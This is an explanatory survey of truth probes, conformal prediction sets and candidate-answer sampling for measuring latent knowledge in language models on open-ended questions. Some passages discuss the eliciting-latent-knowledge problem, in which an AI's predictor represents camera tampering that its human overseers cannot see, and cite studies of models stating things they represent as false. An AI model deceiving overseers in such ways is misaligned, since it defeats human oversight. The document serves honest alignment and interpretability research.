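# Calibrated candidate answer sets for probing what language models know on open-ended questions

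## What probing a model on an open question involves

Probing examines the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its output, to find out what information the network holds. Researchers probe large language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because a wrong written answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or holds it but failed to produce it. The usual tool is a truth probe, a small and generally linear classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a stated answer is correct. The probe can score the options that come with a multiple-choice question, but for an open-ended question someone has to supply candidate answers first. One proposal is to sample many answers from the model itself, score each with the probe, and keep those that score above a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

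### A question without options

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of facts that language models hold without expressing, discusses the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, so a model can easily reply "BMW". The number of possible replies is unlimited, because a model could name any company, spell the name in any way and put it in any sentence.

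As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and each such list is a hidden state. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's outputs, describes a typical probe. The researcher feeds the model a question followed by an answer, takes the hidden state at the last token, and fits a logistic regression that estimates from it the probability that the answer is right. A classifier this simple can work because activations have a linear structure that separates true statements from false ones, as Marks and Tegmark reported in research reviewed in *Not One Belief* (2026).

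The probe's input is therefore always a question paired with a candidate answer. It returns one number for the question with "Volvo Buses" and another for the question with "BMW". Given the question alone, it has nothing to classify, and training can't make it output a company's name. One could build a classifier with a separate output for every company, but somebody would still have to list the companies beforehand. Experiments on logic also use pairs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. They supplied every conclusion, including the invalid ones.

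Testing a single candidate answer is also not enough. A probe that correctly rejects "BMW" may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and as Gekhman and colleagues point out, knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. They measure knowledge by whether correct answers score above plausible incorrect ones for the same question. This requires a candidate set, meaning all the distinct answers collected for one question before any filtering.

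### Latent knowledge and the problem of eliciting it

Latent knowledge is information that a model encodes internally, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. The model need not be concealing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a model that can answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which band played its first gig there. Models can often recognise the answer to such a reversed question in a list of options even when they cannot generate it.

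Showing that information is latent takes some care because a model's output includes probabilities for answers it did not print. An internal score rates an answer using the model's activations, while an external score uses only the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues show that a model may answer YES to every conclusion put to it and still give YES a larger lead over NO when the conclusion is valid. Its answers are then useless, but anyone who can see the probabilities can separate valid from invalid conclusions by moving the cut-off between YES and NO, without a probe. A claim that knowledge is available *only* inside the model must therefore be tested against external scores.

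AI safety researchers have a longer-term reason to probe what models know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, posed the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. In its example, an AI system runs a vault that guards a diamond, and a predictor inside the system forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast footage and approve the sequences that look good. But some sequences would tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering, which the people watching cannot see.

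An obvious remedy is to train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions from the predictor's internal computation. Its trainers would use easy scenarios, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training: one that translates what the predictor represents into human terms, and one that works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. Their answers match where people judge correctly and differ where people are fooled, so training on the easy scenarios cannot distinguish them, even with flawless labels.

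The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals, but the problem is still open. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated it formally and proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when the feedback contains no mistakes. (They use "latent" for facts hidden from the person asking, which differs slightly from its use here.) The theorem does not cover methods that look at activations, which is a reason to try them but not evidence that they work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a proposal for AI that is honest by design, also acknowledges that a model might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which the proposal's checks could miss.

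Questions about buses are a mild case because reference answers exist and nobody needs to suppose that the model has a reason to mislead. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the most common approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks. A truth probe does not depend on the model's reply, but the worry about easy and hard questions still applies. People train a probe on questions they can grade, and a probe that tracks what people would accept as correct fits that data as well as one that tracks what the model represents as true.

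### Three sources of candidates

The simplest source of candidate answers is a fixed list. In *BEAR*, a test of factual knowledge, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) turn a fact about Uganda into four statements that differ only in the city they name as its capital: Thimphu, Kampala, Buenos Aires or Bandar Seri Begawan. They rank the statements by the probability the model gives to each. This is an external score, but a truth probe could also be used to rank them. Lists like this take work to build. Wiland and colleagues began with 234 relations and removed two-thirds by hand, with two researchers judging independently and then discussing their disagreements. They dropped relations whose facts change over time, such as a person's place of residence, and relations for which the source database often lists only some of the correct answers. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer,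 such as "Apple Watch" when the question is who makes it.

The labour is probably the smaller drawback. The list has to include the right answer, so the method only works for questions whose answer somebody already knows. The list also gives the model information. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that options replace the task of producing an answer with the easier one of telling a right answer from wrong ones. To test this, they trained a model on the options alone, and it still chose correctly well above the chance rate on popular benchmarks. Such success can sometimes come from sensible reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a soda can listed beside Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the can because it is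 the only drink, or it could notice that the other three do not degrade and infer that the question is about recycling. In both cases, the score no longer measures only whether the model knows the fact.

Listing every entity of the right type avoids hand-picked distractors. It also separates a model's ability to identify the right city from its ability to recognize that the answer is a city, which are easy to confuse. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) isolated the first ability by ranking the correct answer only among entities of its own type. A full list is practical for capitals, since there are only about 200. For "Who is X married to?" it would include some 8.2 billion people, and a probe has to process the question again with each name. Gekhman and colleagues consider drawing a random subset, but note that most of the names would be so obviously wrong that any scoring method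 could reject them. A random draw of companies, for example, would rarely include BMW, the one wrong answer that makes the Volvo question hard. Some questions also have no single answer type, such as "Where is X located?", which may be answered with a city, a state or a country.

The remaining source of candidate answers is the model's own samples. Language models choose each token partly at random, so asking the same question many times yields different answers. This takes less work than the other methods, since nobody has to write a list, and it works even when nobody knows the answer. Sampling also produces useful wrong answers. "BMW" turns up because the model gives it a relatively high probability, so ranking "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" is a harder test for a probe than ranking "Volvo Buses" above a random company.

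But the samples may omit the correct answer. Probing is meant to detect knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal, yet the candidates are sampled from those same answers. Sampling is therefore most likely to miss facts that the model encodes but almost never states, which are the most interesting kind of latent knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues add the reference answer by hand whenever the samples lack it. This is a sound way to measure what a model knows about questions with known answers, but it cannot be used when the answer is unknown.

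### From samples to a reported set

The full procedure has five steps, and several recent methods follow most of them.

1. Sample: put the question to the model a fixed number of times and record every reply.
2. Group: gather replies with the same meaning into semantic clusters, so that "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo's bus division" count as one candidate. Whether plain "Volvo" joins them depends on the grouping rule.
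3. Score: pass each candidate to the truth probe together with the question.
4. Calibrate: run the first three steps on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that played no part in training the probe, and use the results to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, supplies the rule for choosing it.
5. Report: give the user the candidates that pass the threshold, or abstain.

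*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) carries out this sequence with external scores. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses scores based on internal representations, which brings it closer to a truth probe. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) focuses on the decision to abstain, which makes sense when a user needs one dependable answer rather than several possible ones.

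The candidates that remain after the threshold form the prediction set. Its coverage is the probability that it contains at least one admissible answer, meaning one that a fixed marking rule accepts as matching the reference answer. The user chooses a target risk, the highest failure rate they will accept. With a target risk of one in ten, the set should contain an admissible answer for at least nine questions in ten on average. Because this is a frequency over many questions, it can't be used to tell whether the set for the Volvo question contains an admissible answer. A set that holds "Volvo Buses" along with six wrong names also counts as covered.

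Conformal prediction developed around closed lists of labels, where a user can always reach full coverage by reporting the whole list. For open questions, however, Li and colleagues stress that the space of possible answers is effectively unbounded, so even a set that keeps every answer sampled from the model may contain no admissible one.

### Three ways to fail

Sampling failure occurs when none of the sampled answers is admissible. If every reply to the Volvo question is some version of "BMW", for example, a better probe won't help. Many earlier methods assumed that the samples always include a correct answer, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* describes as unrealistic. Drawing more samples or adding candidates from another source may help.

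In a selection failure, the model produced "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked it too low and the threshold removed it. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this and may only add competing answers. The user needs a better probe or a more lenient threshold, which produces larger sets. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on separating the risk of sampling failure from the risk of selection failure. It notes that nobody can tell at test time which questions had sampling failures, since a set of entirely wrong answers looks like any other set.

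The calibration may also fail to carry over to the question asked. It relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test questions would not change their joint distribution. Suppose someone chooses the threshold on questions about who wrote well-known novels and then asks about buses. The model may produce the right answer less often, and the probe may give wrong answers higher scores. A set without an admissible answer can still result only from a sampling failure or a selection failure, but their combined rate may now exceed the target risk. The user can't detect this from the calibration questions, which are their only evidence about the failure rate.

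## How a truth probe ranks candidate answers

Whether a sampled correct answer passes the threshold depends largely on where the truth probe ranks it. The labelled answers used to train the probe strongly affect what it learns to detect, which may be something other than correctness.

### Fitting a linear probe

Training starts with questions that each come with a correct and an incorrect answer. For each pair of question and answer, the researcher records the last token's hidden state h, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every number in the list, plus one constant, such that

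p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones. Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, b is the constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model stays as it was, since training adjusts only w and b. To rank the candidates for a new question, the researcher computes p for each and sorts the results.

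Every layer has its own hidden state, so the researcher fits one probe per layer and then picks one. *LUMOS* picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, a set of questions used for neither training nor testing. Picking the layer on the test questions would make the probe look better than it is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found the best layer between 56% and 70% of the way through the network in all five models they tested.

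A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. A model that writes freely may answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", where the answer comes before the end of the sentence. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed the tokens of the answer itself. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85. The two positions are nearly the same when a candidate is only a name.

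The probe direction w can be computed without logistic regression. Armstrong and colleagues took the hidden state for a correct answer, subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers to the same question, and averaged these differences over fifty questions. With this w, they chose among multiple-choice options about as accurately as with a logistic regression fitted to the same examples. But when they instead subtracted the hidden state for the question with an empty answer, the probe was less accurate on science questions than ranking by output probability in each of their three smallest models. That direction mostly reflects whether any answer follows the question, right or wrong.

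Gekhman and colleagues describe two less obvious ways the training answers can mislead a probe. Some researchers pair each correct answer with an invented wrong one. The model usually gives invented answers a low probability, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood rather than truth. Others let the model answer each question once and mark the replies as correct or wrong. The correct answers then come mostly from questions the model knows, and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe can separate these by detecting whether the model knows the answer to the question, but that doesn't help it choose between candidate answers to the same question, such as "BMW" and "Volvo Buses".

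Their own recipe uses only questions that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The greedy answer is the correct example. To get the incorrect example, they sample at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, until the model answers the same question incorrectly. They argue for this recipe but did not test whether the alternatives do worse.

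### Probing without labels

The need for labelled answers is awkward if the goal is to learn what a model knows about questions people cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove it with a method called contrast-consistent search. For each yes/no question, they write one statement that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record a hidden state for each. They subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word ends the statement. They then look for a w and b that minimise the sum of two penalties, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true:

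- consistency loss: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence loss: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, which the confidence loss penalises. The confidence loss is not enough alone, because a probe could satisfy it by giving both statements a probability of zero.

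Neither loss uses the correct answers, so the method does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on each test set, although they also describe a way to choose without labels. Over ten datasets and five models, their probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to make "yes" and "no" equally frequent, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

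The method needs two answers of which exactly one is true, and candidates for an open question don't come in such pairs. "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" cannot both be right, but they could both be wrong. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" may both be acceptable. Turning each candidate into its own yes/no question, such as "Is the Volvo B58 produced by BMW?", would give a probability for each. But the two losses apply to each question separately, so a probe could give "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" 0.95 each without penalty. Requiring the probabilities of all the candidates to add up to 1 would fix this only if exactly one candidate were correct, which sampling doesn't guarantee. If none were correct, the confidence loss would push the probe towards a wrong answer.

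The yes/no format is also a problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge. Labels reduce this risk by tying the probe to answers someone has marked, and the studies that rank many candidates use labels.

### Measuring a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method. For one question, they form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct one scores strictly higher:

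K = (pairs with the correct answer on top) / (correct candidates × incorrect candidates)

K* is a stricter measure that equals 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages K over all phrasings of the question, though the experiments used only one to save computation.

K resembles AUROC but compares only candidates for the same question. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every candidate for easy questions and 0.1 to every candidate for hard ones. If most candidates for easy questions are right and most for hard questions are wrong, the probe has a high AUROC over the whole dataset, but its K is zero on every question because ties count as losses.

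The same formula works for internal and external scores, so they can be compared. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

### The Volvo question under four scores

They illustrate the measures with the Volvo B58 question, using the model Gemma 2 9B, three external scores and the truth probe. The first external score is answer probability, the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the answer in turn. The second takes the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long names aren't penalized for their length. For the third, P(True), they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two possible verdicts.

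| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
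| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", for three wins, and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, for none. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves "Volvo" with two wins. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, which counts as a loss. "Volvo" adds two wins, for a total of five. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so it alone has a K* of 1.

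The probe's scores are less impressive than the order it puts the candidates in. Its highest score is 0.465, so it would reject all six candidates if used as a yes/no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5. "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015. The researchers added "Volvo Buses" by hand because the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. With sampled candidates only, the probe would still have a K of 1, but its top answer would be "Volvo", with a score of 0.080.

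A perfect ranking of so few candidates can also happen by luck. The two correct answers can occupy fifteen pairs of positions among the six candidates, and only one pair puts both on top, so a random order gives a K* of 1 one time in fifteen. The choice of wrong answers matters even more. If the only candidates were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would rank them correctly, so the question would show no difference between the methods.

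### Comparing internal and external scores

The evidence for hidden knowledge therefore comes from many questions with many candidates each. Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 test questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and normally unique. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the reference answer if it was missing.

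The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, 500 for each relation. Training on half as many worked nearly as well, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be limiting its performance. The researchers also made sure that the training questions didn't give away test answers. For example, if the training set includes "Who is A married to?", the test set can't include "Who is B married to?" when the answer is A.

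The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%. (If an external score ordered half the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean that the probe ordered 70% correctly.) The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because P(True), the best external score every time, does particularly well with Llama. Apparently, models can often confirm an answer that they would rarely write.

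The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. A better prompt for P(True) might narrow the gap, but they also tried only one kind of probe, and a better internal score might widen it.

Villuri and colleagues found a much smaller internal advantage in their logic experiments. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the lead of YES over NO, which is close to P(True), separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.980 and 0.989. They attribute most of what others call hidden knowledge to a badly placed cut-off, but this can't explain the gap in K, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the candidates. The tasks also differ, since a logic prompt contains everything needed to reach the verdict, while a question about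 a record label requires the model to recall a fact. The logic results are therefore a reason to compare every probe with P(True), but they don't show that the gap on factual questions is an error.

### Choosing one answer from the samples

A gap in K could still make little practical difference. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues had each method choose one answer per question from the 1,000 samples and counted how often the choice was correct. The perfect selector in the last row picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

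| Method of choosing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

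The probe improves on greedy decoding by only 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms) and on answer probability by 1.4 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so part of the improvement may be achievable without using activations.

Gemma has the largest gap in K but the smallest gain from selection. This can happen because K can be high even when the top-ranked answer is wrong. For example, if a question has one correct candidate and 200 wrong ones, and a single wrong answer scores above the correct one, K is 0.995 but the probe still selects the wrong answer. A prediction set falls between these two measures because it can include several top-ranked answers, so the first one doesn't have to be correct.

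The perfect selector gets 44.3%, so for about a fifth of all questions the samples include a correct answer that the probe fails to rank first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these answers are guesses. If a model samples 1,000 names, the right author may be among them even if the model has no information favouring that name. A low score then accurately reflects what the model knows, but it reduces coverage because the user loses a correct answer.

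Orgad and colleagues earlier reported larger gains. They trained a probe to detect errors in greedy answers and used it to choose among 30 samples per question, on trivia, arithmetic and a test of whom a pronoun refers to. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe did better overall on all three than greedy decoding, majority vote or a random choice. They also grouped the trivia questions by how the model answered when asked repeatedly. The probe barely improved accuracy when the model mostly answered correctly, but raised it by 30 to 40 points in some cases when the model usually gave the same wrong answer and occasionally the right one, or split its replies between a right and a wrong answer.

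Those figures overstate what a user would gain. When one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, majority vote fails by definition, so any method that sometimes departs from the majority will look good on that group. The experiment also didn't compare the probe with answer probability. Gekhman and colleagues later added that comparison to check whether the probe was merely finding the most probable complete answer. Orgad and colleagues present selection as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend it for reducing errors.

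Armstrong and colleagues found no gain when they used their method to choose among five answers that the model had generated to TriviaQA questions. It was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for a perfect selector. The method works well on fixed options, where it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They attribute the lack of gain on generated answers to format, because they had fitted the direction to short answers to science questions, while the generated answers were often full sentences. This explanation is plausible given what Orgad and colleagues found about token position, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether fitting the direction to answers in the same format would help.

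A fixed cut-off on the probe's score isn't reliable either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to answers sampled from a model. It accepted any answer with a score above 0.5, which means the answer is more likely true than false according to the probe. This accepted 80.26% of the answers, but only 64.06% of those were correct. Conformal calibration doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities.

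### Does a good ranking show knowledge?

A probe can rank answers well without detecting whether they are true. The most obvious alternative is that it measures likelihood, and the training method of Gekhman and colleagues doesn't rule this out. Their correct examples are greedy answers, which have high probability under the model, and their incorrect examples come from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce less probable ones. A probe that measured only likelihood could therefore fit the training set well. However, it would rank "BMW" first for the Volvo question, and its K over the whole test set would be close to that of answer probability. The actual probe does much better, so likelihood can be at most part of what it measures.

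Another possibility is that the probe detects how difficult the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states for the question alone to predict whether that model would answer correctly. They then trained similar probes on a different model's hidden states for the same question. These outside probes did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. This works because models agree about 80% of the time on which factual questions they get right. On questions that only one of the models answered correctly, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

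A probe that only sees the question gives every candidate the same score, so it cannot raise K. This is a good reason to prefer K to an AUROC that pools answers from many questions. But the experiment also gives a reason to test whether a probe on another model's hidden states would rank the same candidates equally well, which K alone doesn't show. If it did, the ranking would be weak evidence of what this particular model knows.

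A candidate's visible features can also reveal whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. A baseline that used only ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, did better than the probes. For a model with 4 billion parameters under strict marking, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. The incorrect conclusions were often fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone. The researchers also found that marking answers by shared keywords creates a false signal, because the labels then depend on the wording.

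Short names leave less room for such clues but don't remove them. In the Volvo example, a word from the question appears in both correct answers and in none of the wrong ones, so a probe that favoured repeated words would also have ranked these six candidates perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues excluded questions that contain the full reference answer, but this question contains only half of it. Villuri and colleagues control for clues in the answers by removing the premises and testing how well a probe can judge the conclusion alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. The equivalent here would be to score the company names without the question.

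A fourth explanation is that the probe benefits from labelled examples that the external scores never receive. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined cases in which a probe and a model's output disagree about a factual question. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small by current standards, and three datasets of questions with two possible answers. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs in every case, by less than one point for GPT-J on general yes/no questions and by about 20 points on judging factual claims. But when they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, which gave it labelled examples too, its output was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and less accurate by 1.7 points on the third.

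Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three types. In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. They use "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, without implying that the model intends to mislead. Only the dataset of factual claims had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. In general, the probes did better because their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, rather than because they revealed facts that the output got wrong. Averaging the probe's and the output's probabilities, with a weight chosen on separate questions, beat the probe alone in four of six cases. On science questions, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% with the probe alone to 90.5%. So the output contains information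 that the probe doesn't capture, and a ranking that uses both may be better than one that uses either alone.

Hidden states also encode which answer the model will give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%. When a model is usually right, the two options mostly coincide, so a probe meant to detect truth may partly detect the model's choice. *Not One Belief* reports a similar effect in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B. It fitted a correctness probe to the model's first answers and left the probe unchanged while the user replied. The probe's score moved with the answer the model kept.

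This matters most for a model that states things it represents as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes on a model's own responses in a game that involved lying, and the probes did not rank the lies consistently. The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception are available. The probe in the Volvo example had no such training data.

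Finally, the correct answer can rank first by elimination. A model might encode that BMW makes the B58 engine and that the question is about a bus, but nothing about Volvo Buses. "Volvo Buses" would then rank first because the alternatives score badly, and another bus maker might score just as well. Under K, this counts as knowledge unless the candidate set includes such a bus maker. K also depends on how the candidates are grouped. If "BMW" and "BMW Group" counted as one company, with the higher of their scores, K for P(True) would rise from 5/8 to 4/6 without any change in the model.

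## Sampling, grouping and marking the candidates

Researchers have to decide how to sample the answers, how to group them and which ones to count as correct before they can measure a probe's ranking.

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) collected 50 replies from Qwen3-8B to a trivia question asking which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. Grouping the replies by meaning left two candidates, Antwerp with 36 replies and Madrid with 14. The reference answer, Amsterdam, was not among them, so this was a sampling failure. More samples, looser grouping or a more lenient definition of a match might have changed this result.

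### Temperature and the number of samples

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature adjusts these probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. Gekhman and colleagues drew their 1,000 candidates per question at temperature 1, and used a temperature of 2 only to find wrong answers for training the probe. Azizi drew answers at 0.5, which makes improbable answers rarer than they are at temperature 1.

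Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also use a temperature of 1, but add a top-p filter of 0.9. At each step, the model can only choose from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. This removes a lot of nonsense, but it can also exclude a correct answer. If the tokens that begin wrong answers already make up 90%, the first token of the right answer can't be chosen, however many samples one draws.

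Without such a filter, more draws always help. If each draw produces a particular answer with probability p, the chance that k independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Probability of the answer | 20 draws | 50 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 99% | ≈ 100% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 39% | ≈ 100% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 5% | 63% |
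| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |

Here p should be the total probability of all acceptable wordings of the answer. "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012 in the bus example, so it would appear in a set of 20 draws only about 21% of the time, but almost certainly in a set of 1,000. A 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once requires roughly 3/p draws, or about 3,000 when p is 0.001.

The formula also explains why extra samples bring diminishing returns, because the first few draws find the probable answers and those that remain are improbable. Azizi compared pools of 5 to 50 replies per question. For model and dataset pairs in which fewer than 90% of questions had a matching answer after five replies, going to 50 raised that share by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points. The first five extra replies added 2.2 points on average, but by the end another five added only 0.3. Li and colleagues found the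 same levelling off. In Gekhman and colleagues' questions about authors, the last 200 of 1,000 answers from Mistral-7B added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers seen. The correct answer may still be missing, since its probability can be far smaller than that.

More draws also bring in stray wrong answers. When Azizi asked Qwen3-8B who directed *Touching the Void* and two other films, 48 of the 50 replies correctly named Kevin Macdonald, one named Andy Anderson and one named Mike Leigh. The final prediction set contained all three names.

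### Rewording the question

To produce Azizi's 50 replies, the model first wrote five "clarifications" of the question at temperature 0.7, then answered each one ten times. A clarification simply rephrases a clear factual question, but if the question is ambiguous, it should pick out one of the possible meanings.

Sampling answers to several wordings of a question could widen the pool because the probability of an answer depends on the prompt. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 under four of five wordings and 0.2 under the fifth. Ten answers to each wording would include it about 90% of the time, while 50 answers to one of the first four would include it only about 5% of the time.

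It isn't clear how often this happens. Azizi used clarifications in all the main experiments, so the results don't show whether 50 replies to the original wording would have found fewer correct answers. A rewording can also change the meaning, and its replies then answer a different question, so a probe should score every candidate together with the original question. Azizi also hoped to identify ambiguous questions by the disagreement between their clarifications, but this worked only a little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.63.

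### Grouping replies by meaning

Li and colleagues group two answers together if each entails the other. They test this with a classifier that labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "Volvo Buses makes the B58" arguably entails "Volvo makes the B58", but the reverse does not hold, because Volvo has other divisions. A strict two-way test would put these answers in separate groups.

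Azizi groups replies by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The first reply starts a cluster, and every other reply with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it joins that cluster. The first reply left over starts the next cluster, and so on. This is fast, but the result depends on the order of the replies. Suppose reply B has a similarity of 0.75 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.6 to each other. If A comes first, C gets its own cluster, but if B comes first, all three form one cluster.

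A language model can also judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and it can follow written instructions, such as treating a company and its divisions as one answer. But 50 different replies form 1,225 pairs, so comparing each new reply with one member of every existing cluster takes less compute than comparing every pair.

Any of these methods can group replies that give different answers. In Azizi's procedure, the most frequent reply represents its cluster, but the cluster is also marked correct if any other member contains the reference answer. Suppose one reply to the museum question had given the correct answer, Amsterdam, and a loose grouping rule had put all the cities together. The cluster would be marked correct even though the user would see its most frequent reply, "Antwerp".

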